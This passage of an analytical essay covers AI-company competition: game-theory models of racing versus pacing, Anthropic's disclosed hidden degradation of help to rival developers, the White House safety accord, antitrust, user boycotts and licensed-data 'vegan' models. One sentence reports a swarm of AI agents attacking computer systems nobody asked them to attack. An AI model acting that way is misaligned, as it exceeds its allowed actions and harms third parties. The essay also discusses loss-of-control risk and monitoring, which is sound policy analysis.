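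Anthropic adopted the three practices first, but that is weak evidence that it caused its rivals to adopt them. Its rivals were dealing with the same governments and many of the same dangers, and researchers take ideas with them when they move between companies. The practices were also fairly easy to copy. A research team costs money and a written policy takes effort, but neither has to restrict what customers do. Amodei also gives an example of a more expensive restraint. Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race, but OpenAI started one anyway by releasing ChatGPT. Amodei says the delay had real commercial consequences and set Anthropic's culture, but he doesn't claim that any rival followed its example.

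Embarrassment and recruitment can therefore spread a standard that no customer asked for and that Tsoy's firms would never adopt. They seem to work best when the standard requires little sacrifice or when outsiders can check it. Companies are more likely to copy a document that journalists can read than a delay that gives up a year's lead.

### Safety as a commercial weapon

Anthropic's critics agree that safety is good for its business, and this worries them. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that companies that sell models are in a weak position because cheaper open-weight models soon catch up with whatever they release. They therefore need direct relationships with users and the data those users produce, and Thompson notes that Anthropic's safety measures keep supplying both. With Fable 5, the company began retaining all user data for 30 days, saying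 this was necessary to stop people from getting around the safeguards. Thompson can imagine Anthropic later using safety to justify training on that data, and he expects it to give the same justification for restricting other software companies' access to its models.

Thompson thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe that they alone take the dangers of AI seriously enough, and that their sincerity is the company's great strength. OpenAI spent years divided over whether it was a laboratory or a consumer business, and lost many researchers to Anthropic. Anthropic can offer those researchers a mission that never seems to conflict with making money. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which describes every self-serving decision as good for its users and is often right. But people can do without a smartphone, and he is much less comfortable with that kind of certainty in a company trying to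 build superintelligence.

So Thompson accepts a version of the view that constraint helps a company compete, but not that this makes the constraint good. One of his examples had already caused an outcry. Anthropic's 319-page system card on the safety of Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give worse help to anyone developing a leading language model, without telling them. Willison (2026) reprints the passage. When users asked about building the software and chips used to train such models, Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it didn't want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms, which already banned using Claude to build competing models.

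Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, objected to this conduct. Goldman quotes him as calling it "secret sabotage" that greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball did not say in this remark that the argument is correct. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained more specifically that Anthropic could still use its own best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the gap in power would grow.

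Anthropic apologised within about a day and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a longer explanation, which Willison reprints, it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic had hidden this one to release the model quickly. It now promised to pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to tell the user each time. A spokesperson warned that more harmless requests might trip the safeguards while the company improved them.

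The reply addresses the secrecy, which was the worst part for anyone who believes that ethics and quality go together. Customers could not tell whether a failure was deliberate, and it is risky to build a business on a model that may be secretly limiting its performance. The reply also shows that honesty can make a model less helpful, since the visible safeguard is likely to interrupt more harmless work than the hidden one.

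Howard's complaint still applies after the apology, because Anthropic kept the restriction. The restriction differs from the practices in Amodei's race to the top. If a rival copies a responsible scaling policy, both companies become more careful. If every leading company refused to help others build leading models, newcomers would lose a valuable tool and the established companies would keep their lead. That might still be worthwhile if newcomers would be more reckless, as Anthropic says it fears, but Anthropic would benefit whether or not the fear is justified.

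Anthropic's motives are hard for outsiders to determine. In an earlier issue of his newsletter, quoted by Reece (2026), Thompson writes that Anthropic's employees see a regrettable safety decision where he sees an understandable business decision to cut off competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei had already, in 2025, called it an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) similarly quotes him as saying he has "never advocated" banning the open-weight models that compete with Claude.

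Amodei's better evidence is the business Anthropic has turned down. His list of expensive choices, in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, includes delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei grants that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons.

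Customers can decide what to buy without settling the question of motive. Under the revised policy, a researcher can see when a request goes to Opus 4.8 and take the work to another company's model.

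## The view that only shared rules make restraint affordable

Nick Clegg warned that asking artists' permission would kill Britain's AI industry if Britain alone required it. Advocates of shared rules accept much of that warning as a fair description of a market without rules, because a company that pays for its training text when its competitors don't will probably lose customers. This is why they want rules that apply to every company. If all of them have to pay, they argue, none falls behind the others.

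Suppose two companies sell similar models. If neither pays for the text it uses, each earns $50 million a year. If only one starts paying, licence fees and lost customers cut its profit to $30 million, while its rival's rises to $65 million. If both pay, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns $45 million. The lower half of the table shows the same choices under a law that fines a company $30 million a year for using text without paying.

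| One company's yearly profit ($ million) | Rival doesn't pay | Rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| No law, company doesn't pay | 50 | 65 |
| No law, company pays | 30 | 45 |
| Law, company doesn't pay | 20 | 35 |
| Law, company pays | 30 | 45 |

Without the law, a company earns $20 million more by not paying, whatever its rival does, but with the law it earns $10 million more by paying. Compared with neither company paying, a company loses $20 million if it pays alone and only $5 million if both pay. The fine has to exceed $20 million to make paying more profitable, or $40 million if the regulator catches only half of the offenders.

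Each company still earns less when both pay than when neither does, so neither has a commercial reason to ask for this law. The authors are the ones who gain, so somebody has to seek it on their behalf. Companies have more reason to want a rule requiring a precaution against an accident that would ruin them both. If profits were otherwise the same, but skipping the precaution exposed each company to an expected loss of $10 million, each could expect to earn $40 million if both skipped it and $45 million if both took it. They might then want a shared rule, or even take the precaution without one.

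### When rivals hold back without a law

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and try to explain the difficulty. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), examines when two firms that care only about profit will slow down together without government help.

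In the later model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the safe level, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), so it gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's.

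Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.45 and *g* is 0.5, with time in years. Profits then grow by about 5% a year if both firms race and about 2.5% if both keep to the safe pace. When the yearly risk of disaster is below the 2.5-point difference, the firms would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 25 percentage points of growth, which is worth doing only if the risk is above 25% a year. Between 2.5% and 25%, each firm does best by matching the other, so they may settle into either racing or keeping to the safe pace.

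Both firms prefer pacing in this middle range, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, if the rival then won't slow down too. This small loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down. Pacing also has to start early, because a leader already far above the safe level would have to wait so long for safety research to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

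Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm can break the agreement for a while before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead that it will keep even if the rival starts racing too. The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the risk. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these limits:

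| Yearly risk of disaster above the safe level | Longest delay before a rival finds out |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing fails even with no delay |
| 3% | About 3½ months |
| 5% | About 16 months |
| 10% | Almost 4 years |
| Above 25% | No limit |

Only the risk to the firms' own profits counts here, so a harm that falls entirely on outsiders, such as novelists, belongs in the first row. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

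In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and trust matters as well as secrecy. Each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster arrives. Faster news about the rival doesn't always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. People also seem to respond to what their rivals do. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

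### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives the race between AI labs. Gan models three labs in a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but also means spending longer with dangerous systems.

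Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. (A hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.) If one rule sets the pace for every lab, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate, *r*. For one of *N* competing labs it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three labs, the first term is 0.75 points. It is three times the discount rate because a lab counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the second term is 7.5 points. A competing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as a common rule would.

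| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose freely, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Without a limit on delay, the rule would leave 0.06% of computing power for capability research, close to a complete halt, so the 12-month version is a better guide to what a government might adopt. Under that version, a lab that holds back alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the same restraint would bring if it bound everyone, because its rivals also cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%.

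These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. The 7.5 points are the value the calculation requires, not one observed in a market. The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on the method. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the unlimited rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the average of the two shares falls from 65% to 44%.

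More competitors make Gan's labs more impatient. The safety they demand for a month's delay rises from 5.0 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Gan reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that dividing a fixed total of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. This result is awkward for regulators, who usually want more competitors in a market.

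An older proposal would keep the number of firms the same but make winning matter less. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race, where firm A wins with a 70% chance of disaster because B is close behind. Suppose both firms pledge half the prize, and each values a donated dollar at half of one it keeps. B then gains something if A wins, so B takes fewer risks to beat A, which lets A be more careful. The chance of disaster falls to 55%. Both firms expect to be better off than before, even though A gives away half its winnings, because the lower risk of disaster makes A more likely to have winnings at all.

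If the firms pledged about 82%, A could take every precaution and still win. But the pledge has no effect if the firms don't value the causes that receive the money. It also works only if every competitor signs, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect once they all have. Enforcing the contract is harder, because a company that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

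### What companies have proposed and signed

The most prominent call for shared restraint came from one of the leading AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

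His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies, but made no such commitment to slow down. The payoff table would predict this, because letting in evaluators does little harm to a company's product, while a company that slows down alone could lose the market.

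Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support, and on September 29 the companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team, then an independent outside evaluator, should check that the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

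The accord imposes no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but companies have withdrawn voluntary commitments before. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it to make development safer but no slower, and perhaps faster. When Gan's three labs raise safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also set the pace of development.

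In November, Amodei went further and asked for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic had been slower to put pacing into a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints an October statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company was still working out whether it could turn the pacing ideas into policy. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to block the model first and argue afterwards, since some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

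On November 30, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that superintelligence should exceed human ability only up to agreed limits, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

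A limit needs a unit of measurement, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, so a lab could stay within the limit and still improve its model in post-training.

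### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A national law doesn't bind foreign companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to the bottom is much harder to regulate once it crosses borders. Officials who fear falling behind might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

How serious this is depends on the constraint. A country can require every developer that sells a model there, including foreign ones, to pay for training text. Conditions of sale are much less useful against a foreign laboratory that is racing to develop models in private. Amodei proposes using export controls to keep China behind while seeking an agreement with it, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If foreign rivals are two years behind, a rule that delays American companies by one year would still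 leave them ahead, but with half the lead.

Open-weight models also weaken conditions of sale. A government can bind a domestic developer before it publishes a model, but once people have downloaded the parameters they can remove the refusals, and there may be no seller to fine. Gan finds, however, that openness could slow the race. If every lab published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private and have readers abroad. Gan also models the danger from misaligned AI, not misuse, so the result is little evidence about people who download a model to do harm.

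### Who checks, and who benefits

Any rule on speed requires someone to look inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh expect evaluators like those Amodei proposes to help, because they shorten the time a firm can race in secret. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The payoff table supports his point, since companies that know about each other's behaviour but face no fine still do better by not paying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty is a rival's decision to start racing, which works only when racing is dangerous to both firms. Mowshowitz adds that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be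 the government's only source of information inside the lab.

Unless a law permits it, an agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could look like one. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote of needing an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, citing such public statements as evidence that the companies had already agreed to slow down.

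In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Gan points out that American law already judges some joint standards by their overall effects, and thinks regulators could treat a safety standard differently from an agreement on prices. Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress haven't made an agreement with each other. But customers would wait longer for better models whichever route the companies take, so their complaint has some substance.

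The companies asking for rules are also the ones that are ahead. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, which is an argument for a law written by someone outside it.

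Whether a rule protects the leader depends largely on what it limits. If every lab must cut its research by the same proportion, as in Gan's common rule, the labs finish in the same order. If the rule caps capability, the leader has to wait at the cap while others catch up, as with pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a cap, so the leading company could lose its advantage unless only it can afford the safeguards required at each step.

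## The view that users should refuse or wait even if the acceptable model is worse

Laws take years to pass, and in the meantime people have to decide whether to use the models on sale. Some refuse, and they often admit that they lose something by it. *I don't care how well your "AI" works* (2025) grants that people who go without AI can be at a substantial disadvantage at school or university, but argues that AI has deep problems that technical progress won't fix. The astrophysicist Roberto Trotta, in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI* (2025), thinks AI offers much promise but still wants researchers to restrain their use of it.

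People who hold this view can accept that the constrained model is worse, that most users don't care, and that a rival will supply whatever the constrained model's maker withholds. But they deny that any of this makes it right to use the rival's model or build one like it. Whether people should refuse is a moral question that can't be settled by sales figures, which show how many refuse, or by tests, which show what they give up.

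### What would change a refuser's mind

In July 2025, teachers from several countries published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). They pledge not to mark students' work with generative AI and not to promote products built on "unethically-developed foundation models", which they say include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their reasons include piracy of creative work, exploitative labour and rising emissions. By late November 2025 the letter had 1,061 verified signatures. The *2026 Resolutions* (2026) of CCCC, an American association of college writing teachers, affirm the right of teachers and students to refuse generative AI in the writing classroom, but do not tell anyone to refuse it.

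Some of these people would stop refusing if the products changed. The teachers object to generative AI "in its current form", which doesn't rule out accepting a better version. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* asks only for a delay, so that parents and teachers can study the products first. But a programmer in academia writes in *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) that they would probably have no interest even in a model that was trained on data from consenting people, had no company behind it and was as powerful as any other. The programmer reads code partly to work out what its author intended, and thinks a model intends nothing. An ethically trained model might therefore win over many of the teachers but not the programmer.

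### "Vegan" models

Simon Willison calls a model "vegan" if its developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted data. He first used the word for people, suggesting in August 2022 that someone who objected to image generators on artists' behalf was an "AI vegan" (Mill, 2022). He later applied it to Mitsua Diffusion One, an image model trained only on public-domain pictures and pictures used with permission, and then to the kind of model that the non-profit Fairly Trained certifies (Willison, 2024). "AI veganism" can also mean avoiding AI altogether. The blog Making Science Public (2026) traces the first prominent use of that phrase to a July 2025 article by David Joyner, an expert on online education.

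The comparison with veganism explains why someone might refuse a better product. A vegan can love the taste of bacon, admit that the substitute is worse, and still refuse the bacon. The comparison is less helpful for explaining what refusing achieves. Every plate of bacon requires more pork, so a vegan who abstains may reduce the number of pigs that farmers raise. But a developer who trains a model on a novel copies it before anyone uses the model, so abstaining cannot undo the copying. A boycott can only reduce the money and the motive for training the next model in the same way.

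The comparison with veganism is imperfect because a vegan can eat a complete dinner tonight, while a user who wants a chat model trained entirely on openly licensed text may have to wait. In *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, Willison (2025) tried what he considered some of the first promising models trained only on such text. They had only been pretrained, so when he typed "Facts about pelicans:", one of them continued with a list saying that pelicans were very good swimmers, very good divers, very good eaters and very good parents. Willison hoped someone would release a chat version, but most of the available post-training examples come from models that weren't trained entirely on openly licensed text.

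Vegans are a minority, yet enough people buy soya milk to make it worth selling. The same number of customers would cover a smaller share of a language model's costs, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. A million people paying $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, which might just support a leading model. Ten thousand would bring in $2.4 million, which would pay for a much smaller one. People who would refuse every model, like the programmer, don't add to this demand.

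Substitutes improve over time. In an earlier post about the definition of open-source AI, Willison wrote that no model trained entirely on openly licensed data was anywhere near the leading open-weight models of the time. By June 2025 he had found Comma, whose developers say it performs comparably to models trained in the same way on unlicensed data. But while plant-based burgers compete with beef that stays much the same, vegan models compete with models that are also improving. How long the wait lasts therefore depends on what the user is waiting for. Someone who wants help with letters can stop waiting once a vegan model writes good letters, even if other models can do far more by then.

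### Sloan's "Everything"

In *Is it okay?*, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) doubts that any substitute will match the text used to train the leading models. This text, which Sloan calls "Everything", is all the writing that anyone can reach online, probably with some pirated material added. No smaller collection is known to produce noteworthy abilities. Sloan attributes about 90% of a model's value to Everything and the rest to software and chips, but would concede an even split.

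AI companies pay people to write new training text, and they generate more with models. Sloan replies that only a model already trained on Everything can make sense of this extra material, and that the models generating it have usually trained on Everything too. Existing writing may be valuable precisely because people produced it for their own reasons. Making up a corporate email for a training set is slightly different from writing one that you need to send, and Sloan thinks the made-up email lacks the same "umami". Even a company that spent ten billion dollars commissioning a new internet's worth of text would probably be disappointed.

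Sloan offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. It is also a weaker objection to vegan models than to commissioned text, because old novels and openly licensed code are real writing by people who had their own reasons for it, even if they lack the range of Everything. If Sloan is right despite this, no vegan model will ever match the best models, and users who refuse the others will have to accept a worse model permanently.

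Sloan doesn't recommend that sacrifice for every model. To keep the discussion fair, Sloan sets aside copyright law, and also the defence that people learn from books, since no human reader could answer a million requests at once. Sloan's verdict depends on what a model is used for. If models mainly produce writing and pictures that crowd out human work, building them from everyone's writing is not okay. Image generators are "probably not okay" because all they do is make more images. Claude and similar models are "probably okay" because people increasingly use them for processes whose output hardly anyone reads, and because translation and programming help so many people. On this view, a user might reasonably refuse one product and pay for another from the same company.

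### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Sloan remarks that the companies will carry on whatever anyone concludes. Many people treat a fact like this as an excuse for joining in. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped selling arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

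Glover's essay distinguishes this excuse from another, that one person's act makes too small a difference to matter. He answers the second excuse with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but all the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss, which adds up to one lunch, as in the first raid. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

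The principle covers harms that come in degrees, but a vote in an election has no effect on who wins unless the result is extremely close. Purchases often fall between these cases. Suppose an AI company orders another rack of chips for every thousand new subscribers. A new subscriber who doesn't know how close the next order is has one chance in a thousand of triggering it, so the expected effect is a thousandth of a rack, the same as if the rack were divided equally among the thousand subscribers. Walsh describes an argument of this type by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* disputes this approach, and *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) mentions one difficulty, that suppliers keep buffers. If the company orders chips far in advance and always has some to spare, one more subscriber may have almost no chance of triggering an order.

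Katz avoids the calculation by arguing that a purchase can contribute to a wrong even if other people's contributions would have caused it anyway. Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute to change, but thinks the duty to reduce a collective harm falls on the group.

Glover has more respect for the excuse that someone else will do it. People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following David Lyons, thinks this reply fails once they describe the act properly. If every biologist accepted a weapons job *that an equally good biologist would otherwise take*, the result would be no worse than when one biologist does it. Side effects, such as the influence on colleagues, often defeat the excuse. Where they don't, Glover says people should accept the excuse, however uncomfortable that is.

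### A user, a university and a developer

The excuse doesn't really fit an ordinary user. When a scientist turns down a job, the laboratory hires another candidate, but nobody replaces a subscriber who cancels, because the company was already willing to sell to everyone else. The excuse would fit if chips were so scarce that the company had a waiting list. Otherwise, a user can only say that canceling makes too small a difference, and Glover's bandits are a good answer to that if the user's share of the harm is real.

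AI companies depend on investors' money and appear to lose money on most subscriptions, so Bowman thinks they would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted them. That is hard to believe of a boycott so large, because investors are paying for future customers. *Why I don't use generative AI* argues that even one person's use matters, because companies track how much people use their models and every use is a sign that somebody wants the product. Bowman later added a note calling an argument like this "pretty compelling".

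Bowman also rejects some weaker reasons to refuse. The objection that models produce poor work will no longer apply once the work improves, and a person who submits a thoughtless research paper is responsible for wasting the reviewer's time. One person's use of a chatbot probably puts nobody out of a job either. Bowman concludes that people have no general duty to abstain but do have a duty to deny the AI industry power, and tries to fulfil it by teaching, arguing for restrictions at a university, and largely refusing to pay. Bowman expects a boycott to achieve more by changing minds than by depriving companies of a few dollars a month.

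Influence on others is one of Glover's side effects, and a refusal has it only if other people know about it. The programmer doesn't want to add to a "mass effect", in which colleagues who talk about using models make everyone else wonder what they are missing. Even open refusal may not achieve much. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* considers giving up AI and telling others to do the same, but says this would be "righteous but ineffective" because similar stands in the past came to nothing.

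A university has more power than a single user. If it buys accounts for 40,000 people at $50 a year each, the contract is worth $2 million a year, and it can ask the supplier where the training text came from before signing. The open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (June 2025) called on Dutch universities to reconsider their financial relationships with AI companies. *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) criticises CCCC for treating refusal as a right instead of a judgement about teaching, but agrees that institutions should consider labour and the environment when deciding what to buy. The post cites a 2025 survey in which 15% of American academics said their institution mandates the use of AI, while 81% had to use teaching software with AI features built in. Many of them can't avoid AI unless the university changes the contract. But a university also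 chooses on behalf of people who may disagree, and some of them, such as a blind student who uses a model to describe diagrams, would lose far more from a cancellation than the committee that decided on it.

The excuse that someone else will do it anyway fits developers best, since rivals can serve the customers they turn away. It is weaker for a developer's employees, who may be able to do more good elsewhere. Ed Newton-Rex, a vice-president at Stability AI, left because of how the company was training its models. Stability could presumably replace him, but he went on to lead Fairly Trained, and another candidate for his old job would probably not have done that.

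Some developers make the stronger claim that having a careful company at the frontier is better than having none. Suppose rivals cause one unit of harm per unit of work, and a careful company causes half that. If it supplies 100 units of work, 80 of which rivals would otherwise have supplied, it causes 50 units of harm and prevents 80, so total harm falls by 30. But if its arrival also spurs rivals to expand their remaining 400 units of work by 10%, they cause 40 more units of harm, and total harm instead rises by 10. Market evidence can help estimate these numbers.

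Comparing totals can't show whether causing 50 units of harm is permissible when the alternative is 80. Glover discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams thinks it far from obvious that the traveller should agree, because people's sense of what they can't bring themselves to do is part of their integrity. Glover replies that refusing on principle would keep the traveller's hands clean but let nineteen people die who could have been saved. A careful developer can argue similarly that refusing to copy a novelist's books wouldn't help the novelist, because its rivals have already copied them. But the traveller has a definite offer from the soldiers, while the developer has only its own forecast that it will do more good than harm, and it makes money if people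 believe that forecast.

Glover also imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job to do it as slowly as possible. Glover worries that someone who constantly pretends at work will find it hard to be honest elsewhere. A careful AI company avoids that problem because it can be open about its caution, but it can't work slowly and stay at the frontier.

### What everyone else loses

Refusal may also deprive people of benefits. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, urges universities to reject the idea that they must embrace the future. *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply its author wrote with ChatGPT, objects that the paper treats all use as uncritical, and argues that careful use could speed up learning and benefit science.

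If a later version of Claude could help cure a host of diseases, Sloan would accept the ruin of the arts as they now exist, since artists can invent new ones. In February 2025 Sloan put the chance of "super science" on this scale at between 10% and 50%. If the cures would save a million lives a year, then even at a 10% chance, a year's delay would mean 100,000 more deaths in expectation.

That is a serious argument against making everyone wait, but a much weaker one against a single person who refuses, because one cancelled subscription hardly delays a cure. A critic can't fairly tell the same person both that a boycott is futile and that it is holding back medicine. If tiny contributions count, the person who refuses is responsible for a little of both the boycott's harm and its benefit.

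Sloan assumes that a big enough benefit can make up for a harm. Bowman rejects this, holding that nobody may cause even slight harm for pleasure or convenience, such as to save ten minutes on an email. If both options harm people, Bowman considers neither unethical. Faced with a choice between wronged novelists and untreated patients, Sloan would therefore use the model, and Bowman would say there is no duty either way. Agreeing on every figure for usage, revenue and lives saved would not settle this disagreement.

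## Whether training only on permitted text makes a weaker model

In evidence to Britain's House of Lords, which the press reported in January 2024, OpenAI made a strong version of the claim that asking permission makes a model worse. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content* quotes the company as saying it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. OpenAI wrote that training only on books and drawings from over a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but wouldn't meet people's needs today.

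This leaves out most of the text that a scrupulous developer could use. Wikipedia's contributors hold copyright in their articles but let anyone reuse them, and the same is true of much software and many scientific papers. OpenAI's list of copyrighted writing even included government documents, although US federal documents are in the public domain. So even if the claim is literally true, it is little evidence of how well a model trained with permission would perform. How much worse such a model would be depends on what counts as permission, and OpenAI has also resisted mild permission requirements. Responding to a later British consultation on copyright, it listed challenges with an option that would have let developers train on any text unless its owner objected.

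### What counts as permission

Developers who want permission have used three standards, which demand very different things of the people who own the text.

| Standard | What the owner does | What the developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring opt-outs | Objects, in a form that software can read | Most of the public web |
| Openly licensed and public-domain text only | Has already let anyone use, change and share the work, or has no copyright in it | Old books, government records, Wikipedia, open-access papers, free software |
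| Paid consent | Agrees to a price | Whatever the developer can afford |

An opt-out rule treats anyone who doesn't object as consenting, including a blogger who has never heard of robots.txt. Checking that file may also miss some objections. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch text collection, points out that European law lets owners opt out in any machine-readable form.

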